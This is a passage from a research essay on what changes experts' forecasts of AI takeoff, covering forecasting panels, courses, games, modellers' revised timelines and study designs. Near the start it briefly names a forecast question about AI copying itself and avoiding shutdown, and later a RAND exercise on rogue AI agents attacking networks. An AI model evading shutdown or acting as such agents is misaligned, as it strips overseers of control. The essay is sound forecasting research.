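The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts of catastrophe the most. Rosenberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a useful one, in which a forecaster starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, her forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her forecast rises to 29.7%. One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown.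 They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that the sceptics' description of the concerned position left out the first argument the concerned group gave for it, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

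Some of the difference came from general outlook. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They were more willing to change their minds if someone demonstrated dangerous abilities in real systems. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust in their peers' reasoning than a wish to conform.

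The answers most relevant to takeoff were about dates. The two groups gave almost the same chance that AI would outdo people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed widely about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

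This difference does not show whether the sceptics doubted the software loop. Some of them thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Others could have expected rapid research progress but thought that humans would stay in charge. The Institute listed the long gap that sceptics expected between powerful AI and displacement as a question for further research. If participants had drawn causal diagrams at the start and end, the diagrams might have changed more than the forecasts did, because a sceptic can accept that a new mechanism exists and still consider it too weak to matter.

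### Courses and games

Courses last longer than talks and give organisers an easy opportunity to ask students what they believe, but organisers have mostly measured other things. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* measures progress by attendance, ratings of the materials and students' own sense of how well they understood them. After Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025, 21 of 69 students answered an anonymous feedback form. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, many said that the course had refined their understanding, for instance by making their views on timelines and risks more nuanced, while some said that their overall position had not changed radically. The teaching assistant who wrote the account used ChatGPT to summarise the answers. Without answers from before the course, nobody can tell whether students with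 "more nuanced" views had moved to later dates, widened their range of dates or just become more confident discussing the subject.

A before-and-after comparison can also overstate a course's effect. Among people who took one alignment course in 2022, the share working on AI safety rose from 5% before the course to 37% later. That was an increase of 105 people, but the course probably caused only about 20 of them to switch, because the rest were already heading that way. Students who sign up for a course on takeoff may likewise already be changing their minds before the first class.

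Popular courses could avoid this problem. At Harvard, 274 people expressed interest in a course with about 70 places, and staff selected students partly by a homework assignment. Such a course could choose randomly among qualified applicants, then ask those admitted and those turned away the same questions about takeoff at the start and end of term. Lens Academy has announced a 21-hour course that would suit such a study well, because it teaches students to forecast when powerful AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be.

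Takeoff games have come closer to collecting the right data. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies racing to develop advanced AI. According to the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the organisers survey players before and after the game and planned to publish work drawing on the surveys. There appears to be no published comparison of the two sets of answers. The organisers of Alignment Jams, a series of AI safety hackathons, also recorded participants' attitudes before and after, but offered to share the results only privately.

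RAND ran an exercise with a different purpose, which was to learn how the US government should respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which participants played a committee of the National Security Council. They had to accept that such agents already existed, so their decisions would reveal little about how likely they thought that was.

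Games also raise a problem that lectures don't, because someone has to decide how quickly AI improves in the game, and players may absorb that assumption without noticing. A player who spends an afternoon losing control of rapidly improving AI may come away expecting a faster takeoff because the rules made it fast. In the long-wave experiment, the discussion after the game at least included the explanation that students were meant to learn.

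### Forecasters who build their own models

Forecasters who turn their beliefs into a working model have to state how each cause affects the others, though doing so gives them no new facts about AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a quantitative model with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new model in December. The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the first model had. The group said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

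Part of the delay came from an assumption the modellers had not realised they were making. The old model treated improvements in software efficiency as if they never became harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the speed-up lasted. This assumption and an overestimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding accounted for about two of the five years. Ignoring the compute needed for experiments accounted for another year. In a causal diagram, the growing difficulty of finding improvements would be a balancing loop, and the compute needed for experiments would be an external limit. Both are well known to slow takeoff, but specialists had still published a model without them.

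The change also affected the modelled takeoff after research is automated. With the old model's central values, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's central case, each takes about 1.2 times as long if AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments. Doublings therefore slow down instead of speeding up, although they still sped up in 38% of the new model's simulations. The comparison is imperfect because the new model separately includes growth in compute, which makes takeoff faster.

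These are changes in a model, and its builders' own forecasts can differ from its output. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran the new model with his own parameter values and got a 43% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of full coding automation. His personal forecast was higher, at 60%, mainly because the model left out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. A researcher who treated the model's output as his belief would have underestimated how likely he thought a fast takeoff was.

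The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) keeps the two apart and gives a dated history of the forecasters' personal views. Lifland's median dates for AGI, which the group takes to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved as follows:

| When he gave the date | Median | Reasons he gives |
|---|---|---|
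| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the first model, and better test results than he had expected |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished versions of the first model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the new model |

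Building the first model helped to bring his date forward by four years, and correcting and replacing it helped to push the date back by four, leaving him with his original date but different reasons for it. Model building can change an expert's forecast, but the new forecast may rest on a mistake in the model. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had brought his median for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland had made a similar change.

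All this evidence comes from the forecasters' own accounts. Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he changed his mind on two occasions in 2024, and there was no comparison group of people who spent those months thinking about AI without building a model. The modellers' existing views can also shape the model, because they choose many of its values by judgement and have acknowledged that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fit those views. Still, dated forecasts with a reason for each change are better evidence than a general impression that modelling was useful.

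The people who built the system dynamics model of pausing AI gave a general impression of this kind in 2026, writing that assumptions they had never examined became visible and uncomfortable once they had to make them precise enough to calculate with. They started with plain-English stories about feedback loops, such as better AI attracting investment that pays for still better AI, and turned these into maps and then equations. When a step was hard to specify, they took this as a sign that they didn't understand that part of the system and went back to the research literature.

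They also revised the model when it produced results they found implausible. That is a reasonable way to find errors, but it makes their strongest expectations less likely to change, because they doubt the model first when a result surprises them. Kokotajlo did roughly the opposite. His intuition was that full coding automation was no more than five years away. When the December model clashed with his intuitions, he decided that they were probably wrong and mostly followed the model. The same exercise can therefore change one expert's beliefs but not another's, depending on whether the expert trusts the model or their own intuitions more when the two conflict.

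The pause modellers do not list which assumptions changed, and they apparently did not separately record what each of them believed at the start. Their early stories and maps show some of these beliefs, but those were already joint work. Readers therefore cannot tell which links the modelling added and which it only made explicit. Doyle and colleagues found the same problem in workshops.

In later work in 2026, the AI Futures Project's modellers realised they had not allowed for training time, the delay that Ord says makes an asymptote harder to reach. Adding this delay reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff in their simulations.

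## When answers move between rounds, what moved them?

The AI Futures Project's forecasters can usually say what they were working on when one of their forecast dates moved. The organisers of a panel with several hundred members see only that the answers changed between rounds, and have to work out why.

The best example so far comes from LEAP, the monthly expert panel. In summer 2025, members gave probabilities for how much AI will have affected society by 2040, and nine months later they answered the same question again. They used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact. Credit cards, a "technology of the decade", are at Level 7, electricity is at Level 8, agriculture at Level 9 and the rise of humans at Level 10. A member's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by her probabilities, so she raises it by 0.2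 if she moves 20 percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these averages for people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. If the changes followed a bell curve, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, more than four times the experts' average rise.

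The size of the shift also depends on the statistic. The share of experts who thought Level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, but the average probability that experts gave to Level 9 or above was 32% in the first round, according to Murphy and colleagues, and 35% in the eighth. The two groups did not include exactly the same experts, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that experts mostly became more doubtful that AI would have a small impact, and only slightly more inclined to expect a transformation on the scale of agriculture.

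None of this shows that anyone changed their mind about takeoff. A member could raise her expected level because companies were adopting AI faster than she had expected, while still doubting that AI would speed up AI research. The next round, in May and June 2026, was about catastrophic risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports no third set of answers to the 2040 question in its summary.

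### Six possible causes

New evidence about AI probably explains much of the movement. Some of it arrived while members were still answering. When the eighth round opened on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about an hour and a half. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year. Members who answered on the last weekend could therefore draw on evidence that wasn't available to those who answered in April.

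Things other than the news may also have changed the answers. Members had spent nine months answering questions about AI, which may have led them to think or read more about it. They could also have read what the rest of the panel thought in the first results, which Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025. Some may have used the scale differently the second time, for instance by deciding that electricity was a more demanding comparison than they had assumed. Some people had left the panel, and some answers would have differed even if the Institute had asked twice in the same week.

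Dropout is the easiest of these to limit. If sceptics leave a panel about AI, the average rises without anybody changing their mind. The Institute avoided this by comparing the same people's first and second answers, but the comparison covers only people who stayed. The number of experts completing a round fell by 23% between the first round and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third. The 264 people who answered both times are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who completed at least one of the first three rounds. If the same share of experts stayed, those who left would have had to lower their answers by about 0.4 levels on average to cancel the rise among the rest. That seems unlikely, but if the answers of those who left had not changed, the overall rise would be about 0.13 instead of 0.20.

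A change in how people use the scale is harder to detect from the answers alone, but easy to check for. The organisers could ask members in both rounds to place a few familiar technologies, such as the smartphone, on the scale. If the smartphone also rose by 0.2 levels, the experts probably changed how they use the scale rather than their view of AI. In a study of takeoff, experts could mark the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 in each round, on the same axis as their forecast.

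### The effect of having been asked before

Survey researchers call the effect of earlier rounds on later answers "panel conditioning", which is the form reactivity takes in a repeated survey. The best measurements of it come from surveys about inflation. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, used a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which follows about 1,300 American households for up to a year each. By their twelfth interview, people's inflation forecasts were 2.6 percentage points lower than at their first, and their range of uncertainty was 34% narrower. Nearly half of the fall came straight after the first interview. Newcomers generally expect too much inflation, so the lower forecasts were also more accurate. Kim and Binder think being asked prompted people to look up inflation or notice news about it.

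The effect was much smaller among people who knew more at the start. Households in the least uncertain quarter changed little, while those in the most uncertain quarter lowered their forecasts by 2.2 points after a single interview. People also changed their forecasts of their own earnings much less than their forecasts of inflation, presumably because they already follow their own pay. If takeoff experts are similar, asking should have little effect on their beliefs about topics they work on and more on their beliefs about topics they have rarely considered.

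Time between interviews seems to matter too. The University of Michigan's consumer survey interviews people at most twice, six months apart, and Kim and Binder found a gap of only 0.3 points between its new and repeat respondents. LEAP falls between the two surveys, because members waited nine months before seeing the 2040 question again but could answer new questions about AI every month. They also put in more work than most survey respondents do. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three rounds, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

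Repeated surveys can change answers without improving them. *Measuring Households' Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (Gautier and Montornès, 2025) analysed more than 950,000 responses from about 100,000 people. After a year of interviews, expected inflation had fallen by about two percentage points, but better forecasting could explain only about half of this. The rest may have come partly from fatigue. Experienced respondents were more likely to report that prices would stay the same, and they spread their probabilities over fewer ranges, both of which save effort. A tired takeoff expert might likewise draw fewer arrows in her third interview than in her first, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that her theory had become simpler. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations, which should reduce the problem.

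There is less evidence about experts. Gautier and Montornès cite Clements (2021), who found that professional economic forecasters reported less uncertainty after repeated participation. *Panel Conditioning in Difficult Attitudinal Questions* compares trained survey respondents with novices. The novices answered "don't know" more often, but among respondents who gave an answer, the two groups did not differ systematically in the preferences they expressed.

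These findings give little reason to think that panel membership raised LEAP experts' forecasts. Households could move their answers towards a published inflation rate, but no such figure exists for AI's impact in 2040. Conditioning is more likely to have made the experts more confident in their answers, or more willing to give one. Narrower ranges in a later round therefore may not mean that the evidence about takeoff has become clearer.

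### Feedback from other panelists

In some studies the organisers want panelists to influence one another. In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for experts to change their minds and harder for the most senior person to dominate. The answers usually move closer together, but this can happen because experts have better information or because they are reluctant to stand out.

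Suppose five experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. They learn that the median is 20%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their new answers are 12.5%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The gap between the highest and lowest answers has halved, from 55 percentage points to 27.5, although no expert has learned anything new about AI. Anyone who measured only the spread would conclude that the group had made progress.

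Something of this kind may have happened in LEAP, which is not a Delphi study but does publish its results. Superforecasters began 0.36 levels below the experts and ended 0.17 below. Seeing the published results could have pulled the superforecasters up, but it should also have pulled the experts down, and they rose. The influence of other people's answers therefore can't explain all of the movement. It may explain none of it, since the same run of strong AI results would have surprised the more cautious group more. Contact between experts doesn't guarantee convergence either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project on AI risk, sceptics and concerned experts argued at length and remained far apart.

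To isolate the effect of feedback, organisers could show the summary to a random half of the panel and ask the other half to reconsider without seeing it. The second half matters because people often revise an answer when asked to, whatever they have read. It would also help to show one group only the median and another only the reasons, without any numbers. If the reasons alone moved people's forecasts, the organisers could check whether those people had also added arrows to their causal diagrams.

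### How much would answers vary anyway?

An expert who says 20% on Monday may say 25% on Friday without having learned anything in between. If this kind of noise is equally large in both rounds and independent between them, then

variance of the observed change = variance of the real change + 2 × variance of the noise.

Noise counts twice because it affects both answers. For LEAP's question, a standard deviation of about 0.63 levels in each answer would produce all the individual movement, leaving 26% of people more than a level from where they began. That is a lot of noise, but not an absurd amount, since a member would change her expected level by about as much if she moved 30 percentage points from Level 10 to Level 8 between one day and the next. With noise of 0.5 levels, about 16% of people would move more than a level by chance, and real changes would have to account for the rest. The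 Institute gives no estimate of noise with its results, so the 15% who rose and the 11% who fell could include many people whose beliefs stayed the same.

Random errors affect the average less because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. With more than 200 experts and changes that vary by about 0.9 levels, chance would typically move the average by only about 0.06. The experts' average rose by 0.20, roughly three times that. The superforecasters' rise is also more than three times what chance would typically produce in a group of up to 60. Noise could therefore explain much of the change in individual answers, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in either group's average.

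Noise can also create a pattern that looks like learning. Suppose panelists' true expected levels have a standard deviation of one level, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.63. If someone's first answer is two levels below the average, noise probably made it lower than her true expectation. Even if her belief stays the same, her next answer will on average be only about 1.4 levels below. An analyst who selected members with such low first answers would see their answers rise by about 0.6 levels, and might conclude that the evidence had persuaded them. This does not apply to the superforecasters' rise, because nobody selected them for giving low answers, but it would apply to a chart of "the members who changed most".

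The direct way to measure noise is to ask the same people again after a few days, when little has changed. Some will remember their first answer and repeat it, so this will probably underestimate the noise. Overlapping questions, like those Ambuehl and Huang plan to use, make repetition harder. For example, an expert can give the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029 in one part of the interview and divide 100% among several ranges of speed in another. The researcher can then compare the two answers, allowing for any consistent effect of the question format. Researchers should repeat these checks in later rounds, because noise may change as people gain practice. Kim and Binder found that experienced respondents revised their forecasts much less often than newcomers.

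Surveys that recruit a new sample each time avoid conditioning, but researchers can't see whose answers changed. Sarma and colleagues describe a 13-year shift in the median forecast date for human-level machine intelligence between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Part of that shift could be due to who replied, because the second survey had nearly four times as many respondents and at least 73% of them had not taken part in the first.

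### New people beside old ones

If an organiser adds new respondents to the second round, the newcomers will have seen the same AI news as the returning respondents but won't have taken part in the first round. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their second-round answers estimates the effect of having taken part before.

In the inflation surveys, conditioning changed how people reacted to news as well as their usual answer. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, new respondents in New York's survey expected inflation of 11.5% on average, while people who had answered before expected 2.4%. When oil prices collapsed in 2014, new respondents' forecasts were about 50% more sensitive to petrol prices than those of the most experienced respondents. Subtracting a fixed amount from every repeat answer would therefore not correct for conditioning.

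There is an approximate comparison of this kind for AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked a separate sample for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and LEAP members answered a shortened version of the survey. The median chances of rapid progress were:

| | Separate sample | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
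| AI experts | 15% | 23% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 19% | 20% |

Timing or recruitment, rather than months in the panel, could explain why experts in LEAP expected faster progress than those in the separate survey, and Karger and colleagues mention both. The separate survey ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, whereas LEAP members answered in February and early March, after more AI news. The two projects also recruited people differently. The public's answers, in the bottom row, hardly differed between the samples, which is some evidence against conditioning because the least informed people changed the most in the inflation surveys. The samples also agreed fairly well about consequences. If progress was rapid, the median economist expected annual growth of 3.3% in 2030 in the separate sample and 3.0% in LEAP.

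A fairer test would recruit everyone at once and use a lottery to decide when each person starts. In a panel where everyone begins together, the number of earlier interviews rises in step with the calendar, so no statistical method can separate the two. Kim and Binder faced a version of this problem even with new households arriving every month, and had to treat each quarter of the year as a single period to get around it. Random starting dates break the link. In this invented example, three groups of experts give the chance of a threefold acceleration:

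| | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January | 20% | 28% | 34% |
| Start in May | – | 25% | 33% |
| Start in September | – | – | 30% |

The three groups' first answers rise from 20% to 25% to 30%. Nobody had been interviewed before giving these answers, so the ten-point rise comes from events. In September, the January group's answer is four points higher than the newcomers', which is the effect of two earlier interviews. An organiser who had followed only the January group would have seen a 14-point rise and probably attributed all of it to events.

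The September group must agree in January to take part, then wait until September for a first interview. Some will lose interest, so the organiser should record who leaves before a first interview as carefully as who leaves afterwards. Experts at the same company may also discuss the questions. If someone in the January group describes the interview to a colleague in the September group, that colleague is no longer entirely new to it.

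Using a different form of the question in each round deals with a narrower problem, that people may remember and repeat their old answer. One form might ask what will happen to the pace of AI research as AI does more of it, and the other what will determine how soon each new model replaces the last. Half the experts get form A first and form B second, and the other half the reverse. Suppose that form A brings out one more loop than form B, and that everyone's real diagram gains two loops between rounds. The first half would go from 5 loops to 6 and the second half from 4 to 7, and these changes average to the real gain of two. The method fails if one form is much easier to answer after the other, and it can't remove the effect of any general interest in takeoff that the first interview created.

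### The four-group design

Researchers who want to know whether teaching changes beliefs need a first interview to find out where people began, but that interview may itself prepare people to learn. To address this, the psychologist Richard Solomon split participants at random into four groups, covering every combination of being tested beforehand or not and being taught or not, and gave everyone the final test.

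Suppose that the teaching is a two-hour session on feedback in AI research, and that coders who don't know which group an expert was in count the loops in her final account. The invented averages are:

| | Teaching | No teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First interview | 8 | 5 |
| No first interview | 6 | 4 |

The experts who had neither the first interview nor the teaching drew 4 loops. The interview alone added 1 loop and the teaching alone added 2, so experts who had both would draw 7 if the effects simply added up. They drew 8, so the combination added 1 more. Perhaps the interview showed them a gap in their diagram, and they listened more closely when the teacher came to it.

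Common simpler designs would overestimate the effect of the session alone. Suppose that the first interviews had also found 4 loops on average. Interviewing one group before and after teaching would show a rise from 4 to 8, suggesting that the session added 4 loops, twice what it achieves alone. Adding a comparison group that was interviewed twice but not taught would lower the estimate to 8 − 5 = 3. That is still too high for experts who attend the session without being interviewed first, who are usually the people an organiser wants to know about.

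The groups without a first interview also help check whether outside events changed the answers. The experts who had neither a first interview nor teaching drew 4 loops at the end, the same number the others drew at the start, so events in between probably made little difference on average. If a major result during the study had led everyone to add a loop, this group would have drawn 5.

Doyle and colleagues' long-wave experiment used half of this design, because every student played the game. The full design needed two more groups who took the final test without playing. With students, adding those groups mostly requires a larger class, but they would be harder to recruit from takeoff experts, who are much scarcer.

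### How many experts would it take?

Suppose that experts' loop counts have a standard deviation of 2, so that the one loop added by asking is half a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63 people,

or 64 after a small correction. That makes 128 people for a single comparison. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to get their 25 interviews. At that rate, 128 participants would require about 930 invitations. If 23% of them then failed to return, as in LEAP's second round, the researchers would need to start with about 166 people, which means about 1,210 invitations.

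The extra loop from combining asking and teaching is even harder to detect, because it is a difference between two differences, so the errors in all four group averages affect it. Detecting it with the same reliability would take about 125 people in each group, or 500 in all, and about 3,600 invitations. There may not be that many people with expert views on takeoff. Those who exist are busy, and each of the 500 would need at least one long interview, which two coders would then turn into a diagram.

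Researchers who mainly want to test teaching or feedback need fewer people if they hold a first interview, because they can then adjust for each person's starting answer. This removes much of the variation between experts. If first and final loop counts have a correlation of 0.8, each group needs about 23 people instead of 64, which means 46 people in total and about 335 invitations. However, the result then holds only for experts who have already been interviewed, and the study can't measure the effect of the interview itself.

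A study the size of Field's could still measure how much experts' answers vary at random. If 25 experts answered the same questions twice within a week, the researchers could estimate the typical random change with a margin of about 22% below and 39% above the estimate. That is precise enough to judge whether a later five-point shift in one expert's forecast is worth discussing. The researchers could run this test before the first full round, and it would take each expert only a few extra minutes.

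Small studies can also use a causal diagram, which gives more detail than a single forecast. Before the second round, the researchers would list the main events since the first and the arrows each event ought to affect. For example, METR's October report on Anthropic bears on the arrow from research done by AI to better models, but not on how long it takes to build a chip factory. If experts revised their answers about the first but not the second, they were probably responding to the evidence. If they revised both equally often, noise or the interviews would be a better explanation. The researchers have to make the list before anyone reads the new answers, because it is easy to find an event that fits almost any change.

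Experts can also be asked why their answers changed, but they should first give their new answer and then see their old one. An expert who sees the old answer first may repeat it to be consistent. The reasons experts give afterwards are partly guesswork, but some can be checked. For example, if an expert attributes her change to a result that came out before her first interview, she either learned of it after that interview or is mistaken about why she changed her answer.

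Experiments inside an existing panel would bring the largest gain for the least effort. When LEAP's organisers next introduce a question they intend to repeat, they could ask a random half of the members, then ask everyone nine months later. With 264 people answering the second time, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about a third of a standard deviation. It would isolate the effect of having answered that question before, but not the effect of months spent forecasting AI, because both halves would have done that.
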